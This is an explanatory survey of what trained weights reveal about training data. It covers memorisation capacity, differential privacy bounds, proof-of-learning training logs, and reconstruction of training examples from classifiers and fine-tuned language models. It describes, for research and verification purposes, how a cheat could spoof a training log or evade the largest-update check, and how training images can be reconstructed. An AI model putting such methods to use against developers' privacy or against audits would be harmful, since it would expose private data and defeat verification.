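Even if all 16 stored bits of every weight recorded training data, the weights would hold only 0.004 bits per token. Adding weights doesn't raise this figure much if the training data grows too. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would hold about 0.002 bits per token at their estimated capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight.

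Text is much more predictable than random strings, but not predictable enough for the whole data set to fit in the weights. A language model with a perplexity of 19 needs log₂19, or about 4.2 bits, to encode each token. Even with a far better model that needed only 1 bit per token, the 4 trillion tokens would contain 4 trillion bits, 250 times what the weights can hold. Therefore, no method can ever rebuild the whole data set from the weights.

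Other parts of the history need far less information:

| What the examiner wants to know | Bits needed | Does the limit rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 proposed data sets the developer used | 10 | No |
| A 32-bit seed | 32 | No |
| The order of one million known batches | 18 million | No |
| Which half of 8 billion candidate documents the developer used | 8 billion | At 3.6 bits per weight, but not at 16 |
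| The full text of 4 trillion tokens, at 1 bit each | 4 trillion | Yes |

A "no" in the last column means only that the weights have room for the answer. The answer may not be there, or it may be too hard to find. But the table does show why checking a developer's claim takes less information than reconstructing a history from nothing. A claim reduces the possibilities to a few, which a few bits can distinguish.

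The training method also affects how much of the available space the data fills. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to do three-digit addition using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from written answers, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. They also hid two-digit secrets in some of the answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret bits, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model is rewarded only for answers it produces, and these rarely or never contained the secrets. Data from reinforcement learning is therefore likely to be harder to recover, even when the training has greatly changed the model's behaviour.

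### What an average leaves open

An average of 0.0009 bits per token is a poor guide to how much a model stores about any particular document, because a model doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly. A book of 150,000 tokens, at 4.2 bits each, contains about 630,000 bits. This is less than 0.02% of the 3.6 billion bits in the example, so the limit doesn't prevent anyone from extracting whole books from some models.

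Morris and colleagues saw this unevenness in a model with 20 million weights, trained on more English text than it could store. Although they had removed duplicates, a few sequences stood out as strongly memorised, typically ones with very rare words. The sequence with the rarest words in the training set was in Japanese, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. Of the 20 most memorised sequences, 17 contained text in languages other than English. Unusual documents may therefore leave much more evidence in the weights than ordinary ones, whose content the model can mostly predict from the rest of its training data.

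Recording whether a document was in the training data takes even less information, since one bit is enough. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, membership inference worked almost perfectly on texts the researchers couldn't extract at all. The limited capacity of weights therefore rules out recovering everything, but it is a much weaker argument against answering a specific question about a specific document.

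### Differential privacy: a limit set in advance

A developer who wants a limit for every single document has to build it into the training. Differential privacy does this by making the random process of training almost insensitive to any one example. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one example. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition: training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible models,

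Pr[training on D gives a model in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in E] + δ

Now let E be all the models for which some membership test says that the example was used. If D contains the example and D′ doesn't, the left side is the test's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no possible test can detect more than 2.7% of members. When δ is 0, a positive result can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. If 1% of the candidates are members, a positive result at ε = 1 raises the probability of membership to at most about 2.7%.

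At each update, the usual method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, so that no example can have a large effect, and adds random noise to the combined gradient. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used it to train a language model with a billion weights, with ε at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. With these values, a test with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most 7.4% of members of the training set. They also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and detected no case in which it continued with the original text or a near copy. However, the model was only about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier, and it scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40% for an ordinary model of similar size.

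The guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than whole documents or people. Sinha and colleagues treat repeated sequences as separate, and their sampling could include a document up to seven times. If a passage appears in two sequences, the inequality applies twice, which replaces e² with e⁴ and raises the limit from 7.4% to about 55%. The guarantee may therefore give very little protection to a widely copied text.

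Rebuilding an example is harder than detecting it, so a privacy setting too weak to prevent detection can still prevent reconstruction. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers an examiner who knows every training example except one. A limit that holds against this examiner also holds against anyone who knows less. Suppose the missing example is a secret with M equally likely values. If δ is 0, the chance of guessing it from the model is at most e^ε/M. For a ten-digit number and ε = 10, that limit is about 1 in 450,000, although a membership test could be right more than 99% of the time at the same ε.

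Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, show that a variant of differential privacy limits the mutual information between a model and an unknown example. They conclude that the ε needed for a given level of protection grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values.

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, extend this to examples made of continuous numbers, such as images. They use a privacy parameter ρ, which limits the leaked information to ρ natural units of 1.44 bits each. For an example of d independent numbers that follow a bell curve around zero, their bound on the relative squared error of any reconstruction simplifies to

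error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d)

where an error of 1 is no better than guessing zero for every number. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 numbers. For random data of that size, ρ = 307 leaves an error of at least 82%, while ρ = 3,072 would allow it to fall to 14%. Membership tests, by contrast, can start to work once ρ is well above 1.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also show that the bound is close to what an examiner can achieve in linear regression, which predicts using a weighted sum of the inputs. At the best-fitting weights, the gradients of all the examples and a term that keeps the weights small add up to zero. An examiner who knows all the examples but one can add up the known terms, and the remainder points in the direction of the missing example. The noise added for privacy hides this direction when ρ is far below d, but not when ρ is far above d. Real images vary in fewer ways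 than they have pixels. If the data effectively have only s dimensions, reconstruction becomes possible around ρ = s, so a developer who relies on the pixel count will overestimate the protection.

The usual privacy parameters don't fully determine the risk. Hayes and Mahloujifar (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, found that training settings with the same formal guarantee could have significantly different rates of successful reconstruction. The estimated risk also depends on the analysis. For the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6, a standard calculation allows the release to improve an examiner's chance of guessing a personal attribute by more than 99 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues calculate a limit of 52 points, or less than 0.001 points for an attribute that only one person in 10,000 has.

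Differential privacy also limits what an apparently successful reconstruction proves. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) points out that an examiner may produce a plausible image from a private model, but the probability that this image was in the training data remains bounded. The guarantee is a property of the training procedure rather than the weights. Ordinary training could have produced the same weights, so an outsider can't confirm from them that the developer added the noise differential privacy requires.

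## The view that training must be recorded as it happens

Outsiders can't determine many facts about training from the finished weights, such as whether the developer added privacy noise. Some researchers conclude that outsiders should stop trying to infer such facts and instead require developers to record them. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) argue that the trainer should bear the burden of proof, because readers can't afford to repeat expensive training runs.

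The case for recording training as it happens is strong. The developer already has the information that the weights lack, such as the data, their order and the seed, and usually saves checkpoints during a large run anyway. The verifier only has to replay parts of the recorded run, rather than extract the data from the model, so it doesn't matter that the model can store only a few bits per weight.

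### Forensic and cooperative examination

A forensic examiner has only the model, so they cannot recover anything that training has erased. In cooperative verification, the prover supplies a training transcript, which is much richer evidence but comes from the party with the most reason to falsify it.

The examiner's assumptions also differ, since a forensic examiner has to assume how the model would have behaved with a different history. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that this undermines most membership tests as evidence against a developer. To show that a test rarely gives false positives, the examiner would need to know how similar models behave when they haven't trained on the disputed text, and large models are too opaque for the examiner to know this. The paper does accept some tests, including one in which the data's owner picks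 a string at random from a large set, plants it in the data before training, and later compares the model's behaviour on that string with its behaviour on the others.

A cooperative verifier has to assume that honest replays agree closely and that the prover can't find a false history leading to the same weights. Repeated honest runs can show how closely replays agree, but it is much harder to show that no convincing false history exists.

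A forensic test that finds nothing is inconclusive, because traces can fade. If a replay produces weights far from the recorded ones, something in the record is wrong. The mistake may be innocent, so Choi and colleagues suggest repeating the replay to see how much honest results vary. A refusal to cooperate can also count against the prover, but only if a law, treaty or contract requires cooperation. Shavit compares it to refusing a financial audit, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation.

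Forensic methods still work after the developer stops cooperating, as long as the examiner can still use the model. A cooperative check then depends on what the developer has already handed over. A verifier who has the full transcript can replay it at any time, while one who has only a commitment can check whether data produced later match the original but can't recover the data.

### What the prover logs

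Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed the protocol that Shavit and Choi and colleagues later built on. They intended it for settling who owns a stolen model and for checking the work of outside computers hired to do part of a training run. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), by the same team, argues that someone owns a model because they spent the computation to train it, much as someone owns a car because they spent money on it. The series of intermediate weights is the evidence of that computation, and an outsider who has only the finished model can't guess it.

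The prover logs four things:

- the weights at every k-th step, where k is the checkpoint interval
- a list of which examples were in each batch
- a hash of those examples, which is a short value that would almost certainly change if the examples did
- the settings at each step, such as the learning rate, optimiser and loss function

The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents a thief from copying it or claiming to have published it first. If the data are private, the prover can withhold them until the verifier asks for them. The hashes prevent the prover from inventing suitable data in the meantime.

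Jia and colleagues assume a capable cheat who has the final weights, the full data set and the settings, but lacks the randomness of the original run: its starting weights, batch order, seeds and hardware noise. A spoof counts as a success only if it takes less computation than the original training, because someone who uses as much as the owner did gains nothing from having stolen the model.

### How the verifier checks the log

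The verifier proceeds as follows.

1. Check the signature and decrypt the log.
2. Test whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the prover claims. If the run started from an existing model, ask for that model's own proof.
3. Calculate the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. In each epoch (one pass through the data), select the Q pairs that are furthest apart.
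5. For each selected pair, check the hashes of the data, load the earlier checkpoint and replay the k updates.
6. Accept the segment if the result is within a distance δ of the recorded later checkpoint.

The test of the starting weights is sensitive. At least one layer no longer looked random after an average of seven updates to one image classifier and a single update to another, when both models were still barely better than guessing.

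The tolerance δ is necessary because of hardware noise. Let W(t+k) be the recorded weights and W′(t+k) the replayed ones, and let d_ref be the typical distance between two models trained independently on the same data. The verifier needs a δ that satisfies

largest honest value of ‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖ < δ < d_ref

Jia and colleagues measured how closely training can be repeated on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. When they repeated a whole run of 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and batches, the resulting model was 0.955·d_ref from the original, almost as far as an unrelated model. When they replayed one step at a time from recorded weights, the largest error was about 0.001·d_ref. Software settings that make calculations more repeatable reduced the whole-run error only to 0.57·d_ref and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point.

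If the noise at each step is independent and has entropy H(z), then T steps add T·H(z) bits, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with T. Recording a checkpoint every k steps and starting each replay from one limits the accumulated noise to k steps. A longer interval saves storage but increases the error. In these experiments, one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, kept the error well below d_ref. Jia and colleagues set δ to about a hundredth of d_ref.

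### A run of 1,000 steps

Suppose a run makes one pass through the data in 1,000 steps, and the prover saves a checkpoint every 100. The log then contains eleven sets of weights, from step 0 to step 1,000, with ten segments between them. Suppose also that unrelated models are typically 20 units apart and the verifier sets δ to 0.2.

The distance between neighbouring checkpoints is 5.0 for the first segment, 3.1 for the second, and smaller for the rest. With Q = 2, the verifier replays the first two segments. The replays end 0.02 and 0.03 units from the recorded weights, so the log passes. The verifier has repeated 200 steps, which is a fifth of the training, and would have repeated a tenth with Q = 1.

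Suppose a thief has the final weights but not the log. The thief trains a new network for 100 steps from a random start, records the stolen weights as the next checkpoint, and fine-tunes them for another 100 steps. The resulting log has a plausible start and ends with a working model, and two of its three segments record real training. Producing it takes 200 steps of training instead of 1,000.

The false segment has to cover the distance between two unrelated models, about 20 units, while the genuine ones cover 5 units or less. A verifier who starts with the largest update therefore replays the false segment first. A hundred real updates from the new network end far from the stolen weights, so the verifier rejects the log. A verifier who replayed one segment at random would catch the thief only one time in three.

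The protocol checks the largest updates first because genuine updates tend to be small, since large ones overshoot, whereas a thief who joins two unrelated runs needs at least one large update. When Jia and colleagues tried this spoof on their classifiers, the update joining the runs was much larger than any genuine one. Replaying the largest step in each epoch would have caught it, while replaying one random step per epoch would have had a 1 in 390 chance of catching it.

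Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a cheat who knows Q can get around the rule by using a very high learning rate to make Q genuine updates that are even larger than the jump. The verifier will then replay those updates instead of the jump. Jia and colleagues suggest increasing Q, adding some random replays, or checking whether the model's performance collapses after the large updates.

The test of the starting weights is meant to stop a thief from claiming that the stolen weights were the random start. Requiring an earlier proof when the run began from an existing model serves the same purpose. The chances of acceptance multiply along a chain of proofs, so if a verifier accepts each honest proof with probability 0.98, it accepts an honest chain of five with probability of about 0.90.

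### The argument that spoofing costs as much as training

A cheat could also work backwards from the stolen weights W(t) and look for earlier weights that lead to them. This means solving

W(t−1) − η·g(W(t−1)) = W(t)

for W(t−1), where η is the learning rate and g the gradient. With a single weight and the loss ½(w − 3)², this is easy. If η is 0.1, a training step takes w from 1 to 1 + 0.1·2 = 1.2, and the reverse step is (1.2 − 0.3)/0.9 = 1. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the unknown weights in such a complicated way that no formula is known, so the cheat has to guess a solution, test it and improve it.

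Each test requires calculating a gradient, which is the main computation in a training step. Reversing a step therefore takes at least about as much computation as taking one. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, it took at least about ten times as much. The cheat could try to save computation with fewer, larger backward steps, but on a small digit classifier the errors grew quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001.

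The reversed run also has to end at weights that look random. Jia and colleagues trained two classifiers for 50 steps and then reversed 50 steps. For one of them, the average p-value in the test of the starting weights was below 10⁻¹², so the test would have rejected the reversed run.

They could not prove that spoofing always takes this much computation, but they conjecture that reversing a run by numerical root-finding, the guess-and-improve method described above, takes at least as much as training. The conjecture doesn't cover spoofs that avoid solving the equation. Its lower limit also applies to each step, so a cheat who can pass with a shorter log needs less computation. Later researchers found spoofs that pass the original check, which is why several repaired versions now exist.

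### From ownership to data

Jia and colleagues built the protocol to let someone prove that they trained a model and therefore own it. The log also lists the examples used in each update. If a verifier could confirm every step from a random start to the final weights, the model could not have been trained on undeclared data.

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public data trust, a national body that would collect training data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. To have any bargaining power, the trust would need to know that developers who signed up were using only its data. They wanted to use the training log to verify this.

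Their plan has three parts. The trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and answers in its data and check that the finished model reproduces the answers. This could show that a developer used the trust's data, but not that it used only that data. To check for other data, the trust would ask for a proof-of-learning, check that training started from random weights, and replay selected segments. Finally, the hosting company would compare the hosted model's hash with that of the verified weights, in case the developer had secretly trained the model further. Chan and colleagues concede that replay would be expensive, that developers may not want to reveal their checkpoints, and that no known way of choosing segments has a formal guarantee.

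With the new purpose, the cheater may be a developer hiding data, who is more dangerous than a thief. A thief doesn't know the true training history and has no reason to use more compute on a spoof than training would take, but the developer knows that history and may be willing to use twice as much. Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-transcript. The verifier must accept true transcripts with high probability, and nobody should be able to turn a true transcript into a substantially different one that passes unless they use at least some large amount of computation F. Shavit leaves an efficient protocol of this kind as an open problem.

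Checking the largest updates is also less suitable for this purpose. If a developer adds undeclared data in one of ten segments, that segment may not have the largest update, and replaying one segment at random would find it only one time in ten. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples.

### Committing before training

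Commitments can rule out some ways to cheat, depending on when the prover makes them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger in which a developer commits to the list of training documents, the starting weights and later checkpoints. Anyone can then detect a change to the ledger. But the ledger doesn't show whether the developer calculated the updates correctly, and a prover can commit to a false record. Verifiers therefore still need to replay some training steps.

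Committing to the data and settings before training is more powerful, because the prover doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce. Shavit points out that a prover who wants to fake a history ending at particular weights would have to commit to it before those weights exist. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also uses commitment in advance, because membership inference can't reliably show afterwards whether a record was used.

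In the earlier example with two weights, the two batches produce the same update only when the weights are (1, 1). At (2, 1), their average gradients are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), so the batches are no longer interchangeable. To design a substitute batch by this method, a cheat therefore needs to know the weights at that update. A prover who has to commit to every batch before training starts doesn't yet know those weights, so it can't use this method.

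Choi and colleagues take this further by deriving the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ means joining the values end to end. The prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that honest developers can train on the same data more than once. Public programs then turn the seed s into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character of one example gives a different seed, which produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order.

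A dishonest prover can therefore no longer choose starting weights close to the desired result, or arrange the batches to push the weights towards it. The prover could try different values of r, but would generally have to train the model with each one to see the result. Requiring every run to start from a seed also blocks a trick that Shavit describes, in which a prover reports one long run as several short ones and passes off the final weights of each as the random starting weights of the next.

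A second commitment, made after training, protects the replay itself. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by an outside provider, the model, data order and replay procedure are public before the run. The provider commits to the saved checkpoints afterwards, and only then does the protocol select segments at random. The provider can't know in advance which segments need to be genuine. If three of ten segments are false and the verifier replays three, the chance that all the false ones escape is

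(7/10)·(6/9)·(5/8) ≈ 29%

With only one false segment it is 70%.

Shavit adds that the prover has to commit without knowing every test the verifier will use, which may deter cheating even if none of the tests is perfect. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly keeps some of its detection methods secret.

Committing to the training data in advance doesn't stop a prover from adding undeclared batches between the declared ones, so the verifier still has to detect those by replay. It also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run. If the data arrive in large instalments, Choi and colleagues' method can derive a new seed from each one, but each instalment must be complete before training on it begins.

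### Secrecy and missing records

Replay can expose a great deal of private data. Jia and colleagues calculate the expected share of the data set that a verifier will see as

1 − (1 − Q·k/S)^E

for E epochs of S steps each. In the run of 1,000 steps with Q = 1, this is 10%. If the run had 20 such epochs, it would be 88%.

The verifier also needs the training code. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that code could one day be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Shavit proposes running the checks on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The prover first hands over only hashes and later loads the matching data and weights into the cluster. The verifier then learns whether the checks succeeded. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of verification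 promising but list several unsolved problems, including how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial replay.

They also separate checking declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones. Replaying a log helps only with the declared uses. Shavit notes that even if a company published hashes of all its transcripts, that wouldn't show it had trained no other models in secret, so Shavit's proposal also monitors chips.

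Advocates of record-keeping have little to offer for models trained without a record. These include most models already in circulation and probably many future ones from small teams, whose training Chan and colleagues consider difficult to police. A developer can still write an account of an old run, but can no longer commit to the data in advance. If the checkpoints are also gone, no one can replay short segments of the run to check the account. An outsider who doubts it then has to look for evidence in the weights and outputs.

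## Whether training examples can be rebuilt from weights

An examiner without training records would ideally recover the training examples, which is called data reconstruction. A large language model's weights store too little information to recover its whole training set, but a small training set, or single documents from a large one, may still be recoverable. For small image classifiers, researchers have rebuilt training images by solving an equation that the final weights roughly satisfy. For language models, they have searched public text for a substitute for the training data and made models reproduce whole books.

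### An equation for the training data

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, studied classifiers that sort images into two classes. Each training image x has a label y of +1 or −1, and the sign of the output f(x; θ) of a classifier with weights θ gives the predicted class. The product y·f is therefore positive when the classifier is right, and larger when it is more confident. Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f)), summed over the training images.

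This loss never quite reaches zero. Once the classifier gets every training image right, further training lowers the loss by making the outputs larger, so the weights keep growing. Their direction, meaning the ratios between them, gradually settles. If the training steps are very small, the weights change at the rate

dθ/dt = Σ sᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), where sᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ)))

and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Every image pushes the weights in its own direction with strength sᵢ. When the direction of θ has settled, θ grows along itself, so it must be proportional to the sum on the right:

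θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with every λᵢ at least 0

The strength sᵢ falls exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about an image. In the long run, only the images with the smallest y·f still have an effect. These images lie "on the margin". The others have λᵢ = 0, so nobody can recover them from this equation.

The argument above is informal. Haim and colleagues rely on a theorem by Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), which covers homogeneous networks. In such a network, multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number.

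A network with three weights shows how the equation can reveal an example. Let f(x) = v·r(wx + b), where x is a single number and r again turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the developer trained it on one example with label +1. The output changes with w, b and v at the rates vx, v and wx + b, so the equation becomes

w = λvx, b = λv, v = λ(wx + b)

Dividing the first part by the second gives x = w/b. If the final weights are w = 3, b = 4 and v = 5, the training example was 3/4, or 0.75. The remaining part confirms this, because λ is 4/5 and 0.8 × (2.25 + 4) = 5, which matches v. Training for longer might double the weights to 6, 8 and 10, but w/b would still be 0.75.

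Larger networks have no such shortcut, so the attacker has to search. Haim and colleagues start with random candidate images, at least twice as many as the training set is likely to contain, and give half of them each label. They then adjust the candidates and their λ values by gradient descent to reduce

‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖²

The search also penalises negative λ values and impossible pixel values. In a test with 20 training points on a circle, the researchers started from 100 random candidates and recovered all 20 with a little noise.

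They then trained a classifier to tell animals from vehicles using 500 small colour photographs. The classifier had about 4.1 million weights, each supplying one equation, while the photographs contained about 1.5 million unknown numbers. The attack recovered dozens of photographs, slightly noisy but easy to recognise. Most were on the margin, as the theory predicts.

The researchers made the problem easier in several ways. They trained the classifier for a million passes and started its first layer from very small weights, which significantly improved the reconstructions. They also ran the attack 100 times with different settings, producing about 100,000 candidates, and picked the best by comparing them with the real training images. An outsider without those images would need another way to separate real reconstructions from noise.

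*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes, to other losses and to training with weight decay. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such attacks remain limited to at most a few thousand training examples and mainly to simple networks.

### Other data can satisfy the same equation

Haim and colleagues noted that nothing guarantees a unique solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that there are usually many solutions.

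In the network with weights 3, 4 and 5, the equation depends only on the sum of the λ values and the sum of λ times x. The single example 0.75 with λ = 0.8 satisfies it, but so do the two examples 0.5 and 1 with λ = 0.4 each. In general, an attacker can split one example into two on either side of it if both switch on the same hidden units and keep the same classification. An attacker can also merge two examples into a weighted average if they have the same label and switch on the same units.

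An attacker might reject the pair 0.5 and 1 because the network outputs 27.5 and 35 for them, so they can't both be on the margin. The original attack doesn't include this check because the attacker doesn't know the size of the margin. But false examples can pass the check. Suppose the network has a second input that was zero in the training example, so the weight on that input is also zero. The examples (0.75, 1,000) and (0.75, −1,000), again with λ = 0.4 each, then satisfy the equation and give the same output as the real example. Any larger number would work in place of 1,000.

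Refael and colleagues prove this for any two-layer network of this type that has fully converged, as long as some direction in the input space is missing from the training data. Many image sets nearly meet this condition. For example, most pixels in pictures of handwritten digits are black.

The researchers also tested whether the attack's searches end at false solutions in practice. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started the candidates at various distances. The searches satisfied the equation about equally well, with final scores between 330 and 332, but candidates that started at the wrong distance ended further from the real points. In another test, the researchers added a constant to every pixel of the training photographs without telling the attacker. Adding 0.5 left only vague traces of a few photographs in the reconstructions, and adding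 5 made the attack fail completely. Many of the reconstructions looked like averages of several photographs, as expected from the merging argument.

The attack therefore needs prior knowledge, though not necessarily much. Someone examining an image classifier usually knows the range of pixel values, which is what Haim and colleagues used. The objection is much stronger for data whose scale or format is unknown. Refael and colleagues suggest developers could protect their data by adding a secret constant to it, but concede that an attacker might be able to work out the constant from the model.

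The two teams also differ on the effect of longer training. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from it, while Refael and colleagues show that false solutions can lie further from the real training examples as longer training brings a network closer to satisfying the equation exactly. They can both be right, because an attacker who knows the pixel range can start the search far from most of the false solutions.

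For some models, no search method could recover the training data, because different datasets produce the same model. In *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, Wynne (2025) gives the example of fitting a straight line to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The result is f(x) = x, the same as for (1, 1) and (2, 2). Wynne argues that researchers too often blame the attack when the model doesn't determine the data, and that they should ask which features of the data it does determine. An attacker who reconstructs pictures of cats and dogs that aren't the originals has still learned what kind of data the developer used.

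### How many weights are enough

If each weight supplies one equation, reconstruction should become possible once there are more weights than unknown numbers in the data. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on a simplified network. The network's first layer V keeps its random starting values, and training changes only the p weights θ of the second layer. For an input x, the network computes φ(Vx)·θ, where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and φ(Vx) is called the feature vector of x.

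The researchers train θ from zero to minimise the squared error. Each update adds multiples of the training examples' feature vectors, so the final weights satisfy

θ = Σ aᵢ φ(Vxᵢ)

This resembles the equation for classifiers, except that the coefficients aᵢ can be negative and examples don't have to be on a margin to contribute. A training set of n examples with d numbers each has d·n unknowns, and the proposed law is that the whole set can be recovered when p is well above d·n.

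The main experiment used 100 photographs of frogs and trucks with 3,072 numbers each, so d·n was 307,200. The network needed only about 100 weights to fit the labels perfectly. The reconstruction error stayed high until p reached the order of d·n, then dropped. When p was ten times d·n, all 100 reconstructions looked almost identical to the originals. With one common choice of φ, some reconstructions came out as photographic negatives, because that function leaves the sign undetermined.

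Iurada and colleagues prove part of this law. Suppose an attacker has n candidates whose feature vectors can be combined to produce the feature vector of every training example. If p is far above d·n, each candidate must be close to a real example. Their proof that the candidates don't all copy the same example covers only the case of two training examples. More importantly, the attacker knows only θ, which is a single combination of the training examples' feature vectors. In the experiments, once p had passed the threshold, candidates that reproduced θ could also be combined to produce every training example's feature vector, but nobody has proved that this always happens.

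The law is compatible with the work on false solutions because it assumes that the attacker knows the exact length of every input vector. This rules out the splits and merges described above. A split replaces one point with two others on the same straight line, and three points on a line can't all have the same length. If an attacker already knows enough about the form of the training data, the weights of a large enough network can determine those data.

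The threshold also appeared in ordinary networks with every layer trained, if only the last layer's weights are counted. However, the attacker then needs both the initial and final weights of that layer. These experiments used between 10 and 100 photographs.

Large language models are far from meeting the threshold, since they train on many more tokens than they have weights. Iurada and colleagues suspect that nobody could recover the whole data set in that case, because weights can store only a limited amount of information.

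### Guarantees for networks of finite size

Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, fill one of the gaps in the proof. For the same kind of simplified network, they show that an attacker who finds an exact solution will, with high probability, have a candidate close to every training example. "Close" means closer than a distance that separates all the training examples from one another. The guarantee requires the number of weights p to be at least

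C′·(2d + 1)·(A/c)⁴ × a logarithmic factor

Here C′ is a constant that depends on the network and on how far apart the examples are, A is the total size of the true and reconstructed coefficients, and c is a lower limit on the size of each true coefficient. With n examples, A is at least n·c, so the required number of weights grows at least as fast as d·n⁴. For 100 examples, n⁴ is 100 million, so the guarantee requires far more weights than the threshold of d·n seen in experiments. The guarantee shows that reconstruction works for some finite size of network, but it is a poor guide to the size an attacker needs in practice.

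The requirement is lower when the data vary in only a few directions. If all the examples lie in a space of r dimensions, r replaces d in the formula. The attacker can often find this space by subtracting the starting weights of the first layer from its final weights. Every update to that layer is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so without weight decay the difference lies in the space those inputs span.

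Tansley and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial examples of 60 numbers each that varied in only 30 directions. Searching only within the estimated space gave good reconstructions from networks about half as wide as a full search needed. It also helped with photographs, because 100 photographs span at most 100 of their 3,072 dimensions. The same restriction would exclude false solutions such as (0.75, 1,000), which use a direction that never occurs in the data.

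The three attacks rest on different assumptions:

| | Haim and colleagues | Iurada and colleagues | Tansley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss used in training | Logistic | Mainly squared error | Squared error |
| Weights the attacker has | Final | Final, and the last layer's starting weights | Final and starting |
| What the attacker knows about the inputs | Range of pixel values | Exact length of each input | Exact length of each input |
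| Photographs in the main experiments | 500 | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 |
| What the theory shows | The real data satisfy the equation | Candidates that meet a stronger condition are close to real data | An exact solution recovers the data if the network is large enough |

The required starting weights are hard to obtain for a model trained from scratch, because developers rarely have a reason to publish them. An examiner who knows the seed and the code could regenerate them. But a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, which are often available to download.

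### Substitute data for a fine-tuned language model

Fine-tuning also suits reconstruction because the data sets are small. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out that the largest models take up about 2 terabytes, while the data used to fine-tune a model may take up less than a gigabyte. But the image attacks change each pixel slightly to see whether the equation fits better, and an attacker can't adjust words that way. Morris, Yin and colleagues therefore select existing texts from a public collection instead of generating new ones.

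Their method, SELECT, compares the base model with the fine-tuned one.

1. For a classification task, use the fine-tuned model to label every text in the collection.
2. Calculate the update that training on each text would cause, at several points on the straight line between the two models. To save computation, use only the last layer.
3. Add texts one at a time so that their combined update points as directly as possible from the base model to the fine-tuned one.

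The last step considers the texts together because the best individual matches tend to be alike. Suppose the difference between the models is (1, 1), and three texts would cause updates of (1, 0.3), (1, 0.3) and (0, 1). Each of the first two texts matches the difference better than the third does. But the first two updates add up to (2, 0.6), which points well away from (1, 1), while the first and third add up to (1, 1.3), which is closer in direction.

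The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples for each of several classification tasks. They then selected 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the real training data, and fine-tuned the base model on those. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

| Task | Random texts | Texts chosen by SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
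| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55% | 64% | 81% |

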